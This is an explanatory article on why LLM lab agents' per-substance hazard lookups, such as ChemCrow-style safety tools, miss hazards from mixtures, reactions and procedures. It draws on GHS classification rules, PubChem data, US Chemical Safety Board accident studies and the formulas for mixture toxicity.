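# Why per-substance hazard lookups miss mixture and reaction hazards

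## What a lab agent retrieves when it looks up a chemical

A lab agent is a language model that plans or runs laboratory work by calling software tools, and sometimes robots. When a chemist asks for a way to make a known compound, for example, the agent searches the literature, picks reagents and writes out the steps. Some agents also send those steps to an automated laboratory. To check safety, agents often rely on a per-substance lookup, a tool call that takes one chemical identifier and returns the stored hazard data for that chemical alone. This data, called the hazard record, includes whether the chemical burns and how poisonous it is. But laboratory chemistry mostly involves combining chemicals, and a record for each ingredient may not be enough to tell whether the procedure is safe.

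A language model produces only text. A tool call is text in an agreed format that a surrounding program recognises and acts on. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, described an early and influential example called ChemCrow, which gave GPT-4 a set of 17 tools. The prompt lists each tool with its purpose and the input it expects. The model writes a line of reasoning, then the name of a tool and the input for it. Text generation pauses while the program runs the tool on that input alone and adds only the result to the prompt. The model then continues from there until it has an answer.

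### Hazard, risk and the vocabulary of the record

A chemical's hazard is the harm it can do, while its risk is how likely and how severe that harm is in a particular use. When the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) was reviewing ethanol in disinfectants, its spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the responsible committee would consider the risks of specific uses, such as skin contact with hand sanitiser, as well as ethanol's hazard properties. Even a finding that ethanol causes cancer would not necessarily have taken those products off the market. In February 2026 the committee judged the disinfectants safe without concluding whether ethanol is carcinogenic or harmful to reproduction, according to Personal Care Insights' *ECHA backs ethanol for disinfectants but leaves carcinogenic status open*.

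A hazard record lists a chemical's hazards but leaves whoever plans the work to assess the risk. PubChem, the free chemical database of the US National Institutes of Health, attaches a notice to its safety summaries that laboratory risk also comes from changes in concentration and quantity, new chemicals that a process produces, and energy sources.

Most records use the vocabulary of the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the United Nations scheme for classifying and labelling chemical hazards. It sorts hazards into classes, such as explosives, flammable liquids or carcinogenicity, and divides most classes into categories by severity, with Category 1 the most severe. The class and category together determine the wording on the label. PubChem's *GHS Classification (Rev.11, 2025) Summary* sets out the scheme in one table. A flammable liquid in Category 1 gets the hazard statement H224, "Extremely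 flammable liquid and vapor". Category 2 gets H225, "Highly flammable liquid and vapor", and Categories 3 and 4 get H226 and H227. The first two categories carry the signal word "Danger" and the other two the milder "Warning". H codes in the 200s cover physical hazards, the 300s health hazards and the 400s environmental hazards. Each hazard statement also has a fixed set of precautionary statements. For H225 these include P210 (keep away from heat and ignition sources) and P280 (wear protective gloves, clothing and eye protection).

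Classifiers assign the categories mostly from measurements on the substance itself. Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE) publishes its reasoning for ethanol under each hazard class. Ethanol is in Category 2 for flammable liquids because its flash point, the temperature at which the vapour over the liquid can catch fire, is 13 °C and it boils at 78.5 °C. It has no classification for acute oral toxicity because the doses that killed half the rats in each study were all 6,200 mg per kilogram of body weight or more. Some decisions need no experiment. For example, ethanol is not classified as an explosive because its molecule contains no chemical group associated with explosive properties. A few GHS classes concern contact with something else, chiefly air or water, but none of the ethanol entries depends on what a chemist intends to mix with it.

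The supplier's safety data sheet (SDS) is longer, with 16 sections in a fixed order. Sections 1 to 3 identify the product, its hazards and its ingredients, and sections 4 to 6 cover first aid, firefighting and spills. Section 7 covers handling and storage, and section 8 covers exposure limits and protective equipment. The next four cover physical and chemical properties (9), stability and reactivity (10), toxicology (11) and ecology (12), and the last four cover disposal, transport, regulation and other information. Section 2 gives the GHS classification, which in Chemos' *Ethanol* (2020) is flammable liquid Category 2 with H225 and eye irritation Category 2 with H319, followed by the signal word and pictograms. That sheet is 11 pages long. Univar Solutions' *ETHANOL* (2026) covers the same chemical in 121 pages because it includes exposure scenarios for uses that range from laboratory reagent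 to deicing.

### Why one compound has several classifications

The lookup tools described below take their data from PubChem rather than from suppliers' sheets, and PubChem does not classify chemicals itself. Its staff explained in a 2015 paper for the online conference ConfChem that the database aggregates what its sources report and does not check the accuracy of most properties. Each entry links to its source, and users must judge whether a value is good enough for their purpose. By March 2016, PubChem had GHS classifications for 5,130 compounds from four sources: 3,263 from the European Union's classification regulation, 3,191 from Safe Work Australia, 2,723 from NITE, and 532 from the International Chemical Safety Cards of the International Labour Organization (PubChem, 2016). These add up to 9,709 classifications, an average of nearly two per compound.

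PubChem has since added a much larger and looser source, ECHA's Classification and Labelling (C&L) Inventory. EU law requires manufacturers and importers of hazardous substances to notify ECHA of how they classify them. ECHA's *The public Classification and Labelling (C&L) Inventory*, an early factsheet, reported 6 million notifications for more than 120,000 substances. Software merges the notifications that agree, and nobody at ECHA verifies the result. If the EU has set a substance's classification by law (a harmonised classification), the inventory displays it above the companies' own. *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, from the German accident insurers' federation (DGUV), warns that most substances now have numerous different classifications there. Some differences are legitimate, because companies' products can differ in impurities, stabilisers or physical form. Others may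 be mistakes, and the inventory does not normally show which ones are.

The merged entries are easy to misread. ILPI, a laboratory-safety site, reproduces one in which 865 of 888 companies reported that the substance met no GHS hazard criteria. The remaining 23 gave hazard codes, and the entry shows H319, serious eye irritation, at "100%" because all 23 reported it, though they are under 3% of all the companies. The lines above the percentage make this clear, but a program that extracts only the codes and percentages may miss it.

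Even for a chemical as familiar as ethanol, sources differ widely on the hazards. The EU's harmonised entry, as NextSDS displays it, lists only H225. The international safety card, INCHEM's *ETHANOL (ANHYDROUS)* (2018), adds three health hazards. A supplier's sheet, Univar's *ETHANOL* (2019), lists one health hazard, and NITE has by far the longest list.

| Source | Fire | Eyes | Other health hazards | Aquatic life |
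|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised entry, from NextSDS | H225 | none | none | none |
| International safety card, from INCHEM | Highly flammable | Serious irritation | Harmful if swallowed; organ damage on repeated exposure | none |
| Supplier's sheet, from Univar | H225 | H319, serious irritation | none | Not classified |
| Japanese government, from NITE | H225 | H320, irritation | Cancer; fertility or the unborn child; organ damage on repeated exposure; airway irritation; drowsiness | Not classified |

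Much of the gap comes from whether evidence about drinking should count when classifying a solvent. NITE bases its cancer entry on studies of alcoholic beverages and its reproductive entry on fetal alcohol syndrome, though it notes that there are no reports of the syndrome from industrial exposure. All four sources agree that ethanol burns easily, which is what matters for most laboratory purposes. But ethanol has no single GHS classification, so a tool that returns only one has chosen among several.

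### ChemCrow's safety tools and their successors

ChemCrow has three safety tools. ControlledChemicalCheck takes a CAS number (the registry number that identifies a chemical) and checks it against the schedules of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the Australia Group's list of weapons precursors. If the number is on a list, the agent stops. ExplosiveCheck takes a name or CAS number, queries PubChem, and reports that the molecule is explosive if its GHS rating is "Explosive". SafetySummary takes one molecule, retrieves its PubChem data and has a language model summarise them under four headings: operator safety, GHS information, environmental risks, and societal impact, which covers whether the chemical is controlled. Where PubChem has no information, the model may fill the gap but must indicate that it has done so.

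The first two tools run automatically whenever a user asks for a synthesis, and Bran and colleagues describe them as checking the molecule the user wants to make. In their worked example, the user asks how to make paracetamol, the check finds nothing alarming about it, and the agent proceeds, adding general safety advice. All three safety tools take only a molecule as input, although Bran and colleagues introduce them as a way to assess "any proposed molecule, reaction or procedure". Another ChemCrow tool accepts a set of reactants, but it returns the predicted product and no safety information.

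ChemCrow dates from 2023 and its underlying model is long out of date, but the design of its safety tools is still in use. *SafetyCheck*, a tool in the ChemMCP collection from a group at Ohio State University, reproduces SafetySummary's four headings almost word for word, and the ethanol example below comes from its documentation. *SciToolAgent* (2025) describes an agent that selects and chains tools from a large scientific collection. In its chemistry demonstration, the agent receives salicylic acid and acetic anhydride, predicts their product, converts the product's structure to a CAS number and checks PubChem to see whether the product is explosive. The safety step receives only the predicted product, although the prediction step used both starting materials together.

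ToolUniverse, from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard, splits the lookup into eight tools, listed in Zitnik Lab's *Pubchem Tox Tools*. One returns the GHS classification, with pictograms, signal words, hazard statements and precautionary statements. The others return acute effects, carcinogen classifications, target organs, lethal doses in animals, toxic doses in humans, toxicity to aquatic life, and an overview of PubChem's toxicity data. Each takes a PubChem compound number or a name. PubChem also has a stability and reactivity heading, which includes reported reactions between the compound and other chemicals, but none of the eight tools is built to fetch it.

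Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.pubchem_tox_tool* shows that the GHS tool sends the chemical's name to PubChem, keeps the first compound number that comes back, requests the "GHS Classification" section for that number, and passes on each hazard statement with the name of the organisation it came from. Comments in the code also describe a bug that has since been fixed. PubChem stores all the statements from one group of notifications in a single entry, and the tool used to read only the first statement in each entry. GHS codes run in numerical order, with physical hazards before health hazards, so the tool could leave out the health hazards. For benzene, it returned H225 (flammable) and H401 (toxic to aquatic life) but dropped fourteen other statements, including H350, "May cause cancer". An agent calling the tool would have received a well-formed answer with no sign that anything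 was missing.

By 2026 developers were also packaging these calls into ready-made routines. The workflow *tooluniverse chemical safety*, in the agent-skill registry skills.sh, takes an agent through numbered phases that include identifying the compound, predicting its toxicity and searching for worrying structural features. It ends with what it calls an integrated risk assessment. One of its prediction tools accepts a list of structures, but it predicts properties of each molecule separately, such as liver injury or mutagenicity. SkillsMP, another registry, carries a version of the same workflow adapted for ScienceClaw, an agent from a laboratory at MIT. The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) still cites ChemCrow as the model for safety gates in automated laboratories. It lists controlled-chemical checks first among the possible gates, before protocol validation, resource constraints and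 human approval.

### One call from start to finish

OSU NLP Group's *SafetyCheck* (2025) gives a complete example for ethanol, which an agent might look up after choosing it as a solvent. The call to the tool has two fields. The first gives the type of identifier, which can be a common name, a systematic name, or a SMILES string (a molecular structure written as a line of text), and the second gives the identifier itself. In the example, the fields are "SMILES" and "CCO", which means two carbon atoms and an oxygen in a row, with the hydrogens left implicit.

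The tool collects PubChem's safety data for that molecule, including hazard and precautionary statements. It also checks whether the molecule matches or closely resembles any in a database of controlled chemicals. A language model that the user names in the tool's settings, not necessarily the one driving the agent, writes a summary. The agent receives a single piece of text.

Under operator safety, the text describes ethanol as highly flammable and irritating to eyes and skin, and recommends protective equipment, ventilation and keeping it away from ignition sources. Under GHS information, it lists the signal word "Danger" and classifies ethanol as a Category 2 flammable liquid and a Category 2 eye irritant. The environmental paragraph calls ethanol "moderately harmful to aquatic life with long-term exposure". The last paragraph says ethanol is neither a controlled substance nor a chemical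 weapon.

Most of this is sound, and the two GHS entries match the suppliers' sheets. The skin irritation and long-term aquatic hazards are doubtful, because NITE found that ethanol met the criteria for neither, and Univar also lists no environmental hazard. The text omits Japan's cancer and reproductive classifications, which may well be right for a bench solvent. But it names no source for any sentence, so the agent cannot tell which parts came from a regulator, a company's notification or the summarising model. ToolUniverse's output is better in this respect because it attaches a source to every statement.

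The tool's input has only two fields, both describing the same molecule. There is no field for a second chemical, an amount, a temperature or an order of addition. An agent that plans to combine ethanol with another reagent has to call the tool separately for each, which returns two separate summaries. The agent can reason about the two summaries together, but any conclusion about the pair then comes from the language model, not from PubChem. The call is also the same for a few drops of ethanol on a cleaning cloth as for several litres in a heated flask. ToolUniverse's tools have the same restrictions, since the only parameters they add control the paging of results.

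### What these lookups do well

Lookups work well for hazards that belong to a single substance, and are probably better than a model's memory. PubChem's staff argued for pooled records in their ConfChem paper because no one source holds all the relevant safety data on a chemical and a compiled view saves time. The toxicity entries can be very specific. Zitnik Lab's example for benzene includes the air concentration immediately dangerous to life, 500 parts per million, and their example for methanol warns of disturbed vision. A chemist working with either substance would want this information regardless of the rest of the procedure.

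Flammability is similarly dependable. The four classifications of ethanol in the table agree on its flammability, though they disagree on nearly everything else. The classification also determines the precautionary statements, which include advice on protective equipment. A correct hazard code therefore gives reasonable default advice, but that advice is the same for every task.

Looking up one substance at a time works best for controlled-chemical checks. An agent needs only one identifier to check whether a compound is on a weapons schedule, and a match gives it a clear reason to stop. ChemMCP extends the check to close relatives of listed compounds by comparing similar molecules.

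An agent that looks up its chemicals one at a time will at least find that its solvent is flammable. The alternative is often no safety check at all. When *SciToolAgent* compared its agent with two general-purpose designs, ReAct and Reflexion, on the salicylic acid task, neither included a safety check at any point in the synthesis.

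## Hazards of substances, of combinations and of procedures

Lookups work for flammability and toxicity because the chemical's name is enough to establish them. Other hazards require more information, and hazards can be sorted by how much they require.

A substance hazard is one that a material has on its own, in a given form and concentration and in ordinary surroundings such as air. Examples are ethanol's flammability and the tendency of some compounds to decompose violently when heated or struck.

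A combination hazard arises when particular materials meet, so a chemist needs to know which materials will be in contact to recognise it. At Whitehall Leather in Michigan in 1999, a supervisor mistook a delivery of sodium hydrosulfide solution for another chemical and sent the driver to unload it into a tank of ferrous sulfate. The two reacted to produce hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas that killed the driver, according to *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

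A procedure hazard depends on how someone carries out the work: the amounts, the order and rate of addition, the temperature, the time and the vessel. Even a complete list of the materials in contact is not enough to identify this hazard, because the same materials can be safe under one set of conditions and dangerous under another.

One accident can involve both a hazardous substance and a hazardous procedure. In 1999, Concept Sciences, a Pennsylvania company, was distilling hydroxylamine to make a 50% solution. The solution in one tank had reached 86% when it exploded, killing five people. Hydroxylamine is unstable, and a record for it would have given some warning. But it decomposes explosively only at high concentrations, around 85%, and nobody could tell from the name alone that this distillation would reach that level. CSB concluded from cases like this one that reactivity is not necessarily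 an intrinsic property of a chemical.

### The same-ingredients argument

The case against relying on hazard records alone is short enough to set out in steps.

1. A check whose only input is the set of records for a procedure's ingredients gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same set.
2. Two procedures with the same ingredients have the same set of records.
3. Some pairs of procedures with the same ingredients differ in danger, so that one is acceptably safe and the other is not.
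4. Therefore the check gives both members of such a pair the same verdict, and is wrong about one of them.

The first two steps are true almost by definition. If the check is partly random, as checks by language models often are, both procedures have the same chance of passing, which is no better. The third step is a claim about chemistry and needs examples.

The argument holds however good the records are, because even if every error in PubChem were corrected or each record were ten times as long, a lookup would still return the same records for both procedures. The argument doesn't establish how often such pairs come up in practice. It also doesn't cover an agent whose language model reads the procedure alongside the records. That agent would have to rely on the model's own chemical reasoning to tell the two procedures apart, and how well the model can do so is a separate question.

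### Two ways to dilute sulfuric acid

Chemistry students learn to dilute concentrated sulfuric acid by adding the acid to the water. Senese, in *Why is acid always added to water, and not the reverse?*, explains that water poured into acid first forms a very concentrated solution. This releases so much heat that the liquid may boil violently and throw acid out of the container. Acid poured into water forms a dilute solution and releases too little heat to make it spatter.

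A rough calculation shows how much the order of mixing matters. A worked exam answer from the University of Sydney (2008) puts the heat of dilution at 95 kJ per mole of acid, or about 0.97 kJ per gram, so combining 10 g of acid with 100 g of water releases about 9.7 kJ. It takes 4.18 J to warm a gram of water by one degree and 1.42 J to warm a gram of the acid. If the acid goes into the water, all 100 g of water is there from the start to absorb the heat, and the temperature rises by about 22 °C at most. If the water goes into the acid, there is very little liquid to absorb the early heat. If half the heat is released by the time 5 g of water is in, that 4.85 kJ is enough to warm the 15 g of liquid by nearly 140 °C, which is more than enough to make the water boil.

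Both procedures use the same two materials in the same amounts and end with the same solution, so a per-substance lookup returns the same two records for each. Water's record doesn't help. For the acid, INCHEM's *Sulfuric acid, concentrated (> 51% and < 100%)* (2016) lists four GHS hazards: fatal if inhaled, severe skin burns and eye damage, possible respiratory irritation, and possible corrosion of metals. None of them concerns the order of mixing. CAMEO Chemicals' *Sulfuric acid*, a record from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, includes the warning "Reacts violently or explosively with water". A check that rejects procedures because of that warning will reject both the standard method and the dangerous one.

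A free-text note near the end of the INCHEM card does give the right rule, which is never to pour water into the acid and always to add the acid slowly to the water. A tool that fetches only the GHS section would miss the note. An agent that did retrieve it would still have to compare it with the order of steps in the procedure, so its check would no longer rest on the records alone. Sulfuric acid is also unusual in this respect, since few reagents have a rule of this kind that every student learns. Even for sulfuric acid, *Svovlsyres fortyndingsvarme*, a Danish article on its heat of dilution, notes that open sources offer little practical guidance on estimating that heat.

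The same ingredients can be more hazardous when the procedure changes. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *How to Prevent Runaway Reactions* (1999) describes a 1997 explosion at a Georgia-Pacific resin plant in Ohio. Manufacturers usually make this type of resin by adding formaldehyde slowly or in steps to phenol and a catalyst. An operator instead put all the raw materials and the catalyst into an 8,000-gallon reactor at once, against the plant's procedure, and then heated them. The reaction produced heat faster than the cooling system could remove it, which is known as thermal runaway. The explosion killed the operator and injured four other workers.

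In another case, the official procedure was itself dangerous. Researchers at Morton International had designed a dye process in which workers added one raw material in four equal portions. In 1990 managers at the plant in Paterson, New Jersey, switched to adding all of it at the start, and in 1996 they moved to a larger kettle and bigger batches. An explosion in 1998 injured nine workers. According to CSB's *Morton International Explosion*, operators had noted temperature-control problems in eight of the 32 earlier batches. Looking up the ingredients would have returned the same records before and after each change.

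The hazard of a reaction can depend on both how much of a substance is added and when. CSB's *Synthron Case Study* (2007) describes a North Carolina company that received an order for slightly more of a paint additive than its normal recipe made. Managers scaled up the recipe and put all the extra monomer, the reactive starting material, into the first charge. The rate of energy release more than doubled, and the reaction ran away.

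### Eight records and 247 combinations

Suppose a procedure uses eight materials, including solvents and anything needed for the clean-up. A per-substance check retrieves eight records, but the materials form 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2) and 247 combinations of two or more (2⁸ = 256 possible sets, minus the empty set and the eight single materials). For twenty materials, there are 20 records, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations.

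Most of these combinations are probably safe, and most never occur. A chemist who adds eight materials to a flask one at a time makes only seven mixtures. Which seven depends on the order of addition, which the records don't include. Without the procedure, anyone checking for hazards has to consider all 247 possible combinations or guess which ones will occur.

Testing pairs covers only some of the possible combinations. Seven of the nine companies that answered CSB's survey on this used charts showing which of their chemicals react with each other, and most of the charts covered two chemicals at a time. Eight materials can form 247 combinations of two or more, and such a chart covers 28 of them. Those 28 are probably the most useful to check, since many dangerous reactions need only two chemicals, but a third material can act as a catalyst or start a reaction that would not occur between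 the other two alone.

The ingredient list may also be incomplete, and an agent can't look up a material it doesn't know is there. EPA's *Managing Chemical Reactivity Hazards* (2005) describes a 1994 accident in which workers fitted new steel parts inside a chlorine chiller without detecting the mineral oil that coated them. The chlorine reacted with the oil and burned through the vessel wall.

### Could the check simply flag anything doubtful?

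A defender of lookups could accept that a check based only on ingredients must be wrong about one of the two acid dilutions. They could still argue that it should flag both for a chemist to review, because missing a danger can do far more harm than spending a few minutes on a false alarm.

A check that flags any procedure containing a material with a warning would flag most procedures, because most laboratory reagents carry some warning, even ethanol. If only 30% of materials carried one and each procedure's materials were chosen at random, the chance that none of eight materials had a warning would be 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the check would flag about 94% of eight-material procedures. The real share is surely higher than 30%.

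In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 procedures are dangerous. A check that flags any procedure with a hazardous ingredient catches 95% of the dangerous ones but also flags 90% of the safe ones. A more selective check, which uses information about the procedure, catches 90% of the dangerous ones and flags 5% of the safe ones.

| | Flags any hazardous ingredient | More selective check |
|---|---|---|
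| Dangerous procedures flagged | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Safe procedures flagged | 882 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| Share of flagged procedures that are dangerous | 2.1% | 27% |
| Dangerous procedures among those passed | 1 of 99 | 2 of 933 |

Before any check, 2% of the procedures are dangerous. Among those flagged by the ingredient-based check, 2.1% are dangerous, so a flag gives the chemist almost no information. A flag from any check multiplies the odds of danger by the true-alarm rate divided by the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, for the ingredient-based check and 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, for the selective check. A pass from the ingredient-based check is also less informative, since about 1% of the procedures it passes are dangerous, compared with 0.2% for the selective check.

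The ingredient-based check catches one more dangerous procedure, and a laboratory that already reviews everything carefully loses nothing by using it. But the chemist then has to review 901 procedures out of 1,000, and that review is what keeps the laboratory safe. In a laboratory that uses an agent to save chemists' time, people would probably start approving flagged procedures without checking them carefully.

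Raising the threshold so that the check flags only severe warnings makes it miss hazards again. US regulators have in effect tried both a high threshold and no reactivity criterion at all, and the accident record gives some indication of the results.

### The Chemical Safety Board's 2002 study

After the Morton explosion, CSB searched more than 40 data sources for serious accidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions in US industry. It found 167 that happened between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people.

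CSB attributed 36% of the incidents to chemical incompatibility, 35% to runaway reactions and 10% to materials sensitive to heat or impact. It could not determine the hazard in the remaining 19%. Only the sensitive materials are clearly substance hazards, though some of the runaways may be too, because CSB's definition of a runaway includes single chemicals that react with themselves. The 10% is a share of reactive incidents only and excludes ordinary fires, the kind of danger a flammability code indicates.

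Two federal rules are meant to prevent such accidents, and both rely largely on lists of individual chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) Process Safety Management standard protects workers, and EPA's Risk Management Program protects the public and the environment. More than half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals that these rules didn't cover. OSHA's rule covered the chemicals in 30% of incidents and EPA's in 20%. In another 20% of incidents for each rule, CSB couldn't tell whether the chemicals were covered.

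OSHA chose the reactive chemicals on its list by their National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) instability rating, which runs from 0 to 4. Of the list's 137 entries, 38 are there because NFPA rated them 3 or 4 in its 1975 edition. CSB compared the ratings with the chemicals involved in the accidents.

| NFPA instability rating | Meaning | Share of the 167 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Can readily explode at normal temperature and pressure | 3% |
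| 3 | Can explode, but needs a strong trigger or heating under confinement | 8% |
| 2 | Readily undergoes violent change at high temperature and pressure | 20% |
| 1 | Normally stable; can become unstable at high temperature and pressure | 11% |
| 0 | Normally stable, even in a fire | 21% |
| None | Not in the NFPA standards that CSB used | 36% |

OSHA's threshold therefore covers the chemicals involved in about a tenth of the accidents. Labour unions had asked OSHA to add every chemical rated 1 or 2, but CSB calculated that even this much longer list would include fewer than half of the chemicals involved in the accidents. Industry associations opposed the change because they expected high costs and little benefit.

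The low ratings may be correct, because NFPA designed them to tell firefighters how unstable a material is in storage. They don't account for contact with other substances, except water. In April 1995, workers at Napp Technologies in New Jersey were blending aluminium powder, rated 1, with sodium hydrosulfite, rated 2. Neither was on OSHA's list for reactivity. Water got into the blender, and the resulting explosion and fire killed five employees. The company that had ordered the blend rated it 3 on its safety data sheet, higher than either ingredient.

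EPA's list includes no chemicals chosen for reactivity. When EPA drew it up, it had workable criteria for toxicity and flammability, but it could not find an inherent characteristic that would indicate reactivity, because so much depended on the site and the process. CSB concluded that lists of chemicals are an inadequate basis for regulating reactive hazards, and that regulators and industry should also address combinations of chemicals and process conditions.

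List-based regulation is only partly analogous to an agent's lookup. A regulatory list determines whether a company must follow a set of safety rules, while a lookup returns information for someone to consider. A GHS record also contains more information than a single NFPA number. But a check that uses records to pass or stop a procedure works much like a regulatory list and has the same weakness.

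Published literature already documented the hazards in more than 90% of the incidents. Causal information was available for only 37 of the 167 incidents, and just one of those involved a previously unknown hazard. Poor identification or evaluation of hazards was a factor in more than 60% of the 37. So the knowledge usually existed, but people failed to find it or apply it to their process. Better retrieval could help a good deal, provided that the search starts from the combination of substances and the conditions.

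The gap in the federal rules was still there two decades later. CSB's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023) lists regulatory coverage of reactive hazards among the safety issues in a 2020 accident in West Virginia. The company was using a dryer to remove water from a chlorine-containing compound, a job the dryer was not designed for. The American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA, 2023) reported CSB's finding that coverage under either rule would have required safeguards that could have prevented the accident. A longer list would have helped here because the compound itself was prone to decompose. Lists are therefore worth extending for substance hazards, although no extension will deal with hazards that arise from combinations or procedures.

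### What industrial accidents cannot show about laboratories

CSB excluded laboratories from its study, so the 167 incidents can't be used to estimate how often laboratory procedures go wrong. The companies in the study handled chemicals in bulk. Storage and process equipment other than reactors accounted for over 65% of the equipment involved, and reactors for only 25%. A flask on a bench holds far less material and loses heat more easily than a 2,000-gallon kettle, so runaway reactions may well make up a smaller share of laboratory accidents. But research chemists change their reactions much more often than factories do, and they are more likely to try untested combinations. It isn't obvious how laboratory accidents would divide between incompatibility and runaway reactions.

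The study can't supply a rate for industry either. In *Incident Data* (2003), CSB called its count of 167 almost certainly an underestimate, because less severe accidents and near misses were hard to find. It also warned against drawing statistical conclusions about how often accidents happen. Estimating that would require the number of operations that went safely, which CSB did not collect. The same number would be needed to calculate the false-alarm rate of any list or lookup, because the accidents show which chemicals a list missed but not how many safe processes a broader list would have flagged.

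## What hazard records say about mixtures and incompatible materials

Hazard records contain some information about combinations. GHS has rules for classifying mixtures as well as pure substances, and some of its hazard statements name a second material, such as water. Every SDS also has a section on reactivity, which the lookup tools described earlier mostly do not use. An agent that retrieved and used all this information would catch many hazards that its current tools miss.

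### How GHS classifies a mixture

The United Nations (2024) sets an order of preference for classifying a mixture. If test results exist for the whole mixture, the classifier uses those. If not, the classifier looks for a similar mixture with test results and applies the bridging principles, which are rules for when one mixture's classification can be applied to another. Under the dilution rule, for example, a supplier who dilutes a tested product with something no more toxic than its least toxic ingredient can keep the original classification. If neither method works, the classifier can estimate health and environmental hazards from the ingredients.

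Physical hazards such as flammability and explosiveness generally lack that fallback. *Classifying mixtures in the GHS*, a set of training slides from the UN's training institute, UNITAR, marks them "need to test". GHS doesn't require the tests, although national laws can. Under GHS, whole-mixture data on cancer, genetic damage and reproductive harm are expected to be rare, and the classifier usually checks whether any ingredient with the hazard in question exceeds a set concentration.

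Many bottles on a laboratory shelf contain mixtures that the supplier has already classified. Nobody has classified a mixture that an agent proposes to make in a flask, but a program could work out its health hazard classification from the ingredients' records with simple arithmetic.

### The acute toxicity formula

Acute toxicity is the harm from a single dose or a short exposure. Each ingredient has an acute toxicity estimate (ATE), which for swallowing is usually the dose that kills half the test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A lower ATE means a more poisonous ingredient. REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of mixtures as acutely toxic* reproduces the EU's version of the formula:

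100 / ATEmix = C₁/ATE₁ + C₂/ATE₂ + … + Cₙ/ATEₙ

Each C is the percentage of that ingredient in the mixture. Non-toxic ingredients drop out of the sum.

If a blend contains 20% of an ingredient with an ATE of 100 mg/kg and the rest is non-toxic, the sum is 20/100 = 0.2 and the blend's ATE is 100/0.2 = 500 mg/kg. This makes sense because 500 mg of the blend contains 100 mg of the toxic ingredient. By itself, the ingredient is in Category 3 for swallowing (above 50 and up to 300 mg/kg) and carries H301, "Toxic if swallowed". The blend is in Category 4 (above 300 and up to 2,000 mg/kg) and carries the milder H302, "Harmful if swallowed".

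Now suppose another 30% of the blend is an ingredient with an ATE of 200 mg/kg. The sum becomes 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 and the ATE falls to 286 mg/kg, which moves the blend back to Category 3. An animal given 286 mg/kg of the blend receives 57 mg/kg of the first ingredient, or 57% of its ATE, and 86 mg/kg of the second, or 43%. The formula adds these two fractions, which total 100%.

Ingredients often lack a measured toxicity value. A classifier who knows only an ingredient's category uses a standard figure instead, such as 5 mg/kg for Category 2 or 500 mg/kg for Category 4 (Little Pro, 2019). A different version of the equation applies when more than 10% of the mixture has unknown toxicity.

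Hamm, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of the GHS Mixtures Equation for Predicting Acute Oral Toxicity*, compared the formula with animal tests on 671 commercial formulations, nearly all pesticides and other farm chemicals. The two methods gave the same GHS category for 72% of the products. Agreement was 88% for the least toxic products but only 20% for the 50 that the animal tests put in Category 3. The formula placed 36 of those 50 in a milder category. Across all 671 products, it gave a milder category than the animal tests for 122 and a more severe one for 65.

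Some of that leniency may come from how the study treated the animal data. When a test gave only a range, such as 300 to 2,000 mg/kg, Hamm and colleagues used the lowest figure, which can put a product in a more severe category than its toxicity warrants. They also note that repeating an animal test can give a different result. Only four of the products were more toxic than Category 3, too few to show how well the formula works for strong poisons.

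### Additive and synergistic toxicity

The formula treats toxicity as additive, meaning each ingredient contributes in proportion to its dose and potency. Two chemicals are synergistic if together they do more harm than the formula predicts. This can happen when one blocks the enzyme that breaks down the other in the body.

Additivity is a reasonable default. Cedergreen (2014), in *Quantifying Synergy*, reviewed published tests on pairs of chemicals and counted a pair as synergistic if the concentration that caused an effect differed at least twofold from the additive prediction. Seven per cent of 194 pesticide pairs met that standard, as did 26% of 136 pairs of antifouling compounds, which keep ships' hulls clean. The review *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health* adds that most reports of synergy involve concentrations above what people typically encounter, though it says the question is still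 debated. GHS requires the classifier to consider any available information on synergy but doesn't require anyone to look for it.

Synergy concerns toxicity and can occur without either chemical changing. The mixture rules fail for a different reason when the ingredients react. The United Nations text defines a mixture as two or more substances "in which they do not react". If a reaction during manufacture forms a new product, that product needs its own classification. The rules allow very slow reactions, on the assumption that they form too little of anything new to matter.

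GHS therefore classifies chemicals before they are mixed and the resulting mixture afterwards, but has no classification for the reaction in between. At Whitehall Leather, the formula would have combined the toxicities of sodium hydrosulfide and ferrous sulfate, but it has no term for the hydrogen sulfide that killed the driver. A program that applied the formula to two incompatible chemicals would still return a number that looked valid.

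### Hazard statements that name a second material

PubChem's list of GHS codes includes warnings about air, water, metals and, for oxidisers, fire. An oxidiser supplies oxygen or otherwise helps other materials burn. Its hazard statement doesn't list those materials, but the accompanying precaution, P220, is to keep it away from clothing and other combustible materials.

The EU has added statements of its own, whose codes begin with EUH.

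| Code | Second material | Warning | In the GHS list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H232, H250 | Air | Ignites spontaneously | Yes |
| H260, H261 | Water | Releases flammable gas | Yes |
| H270, H271, H272 | Combustible materials (implied) | Causes or intensifies fire | Yes |
| H290 | Metals | May corrode them | Yes |
| EUH014 | Water | Reacts violently | No |
| EUH029 | Water | Releases toxic gas | No |
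| EUH031 | Acids | Releases toxic gas | No |
| EUH032 | Acids | Releases very toxic gas | No |
| EUH206 | Other products | May release dangerous gases such as chlorine | No |

GHS treats national additions like these as supplemental information. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/878* (2020), which governs safety data sheets in the EU, requires suppliers to include them where they apply. A sheet written for the US market doesn't have to include them, and a PubChem record may also lack them. The omission is significant because the GHS list has codes for flammable gas released on contact with water (H260 and H261), but none for toxic gas released that way, for contact with acids, or for violent reactions with water in general. Sulfuric acid, for example, gets neither code because its reaction with water forms no flammable gas.

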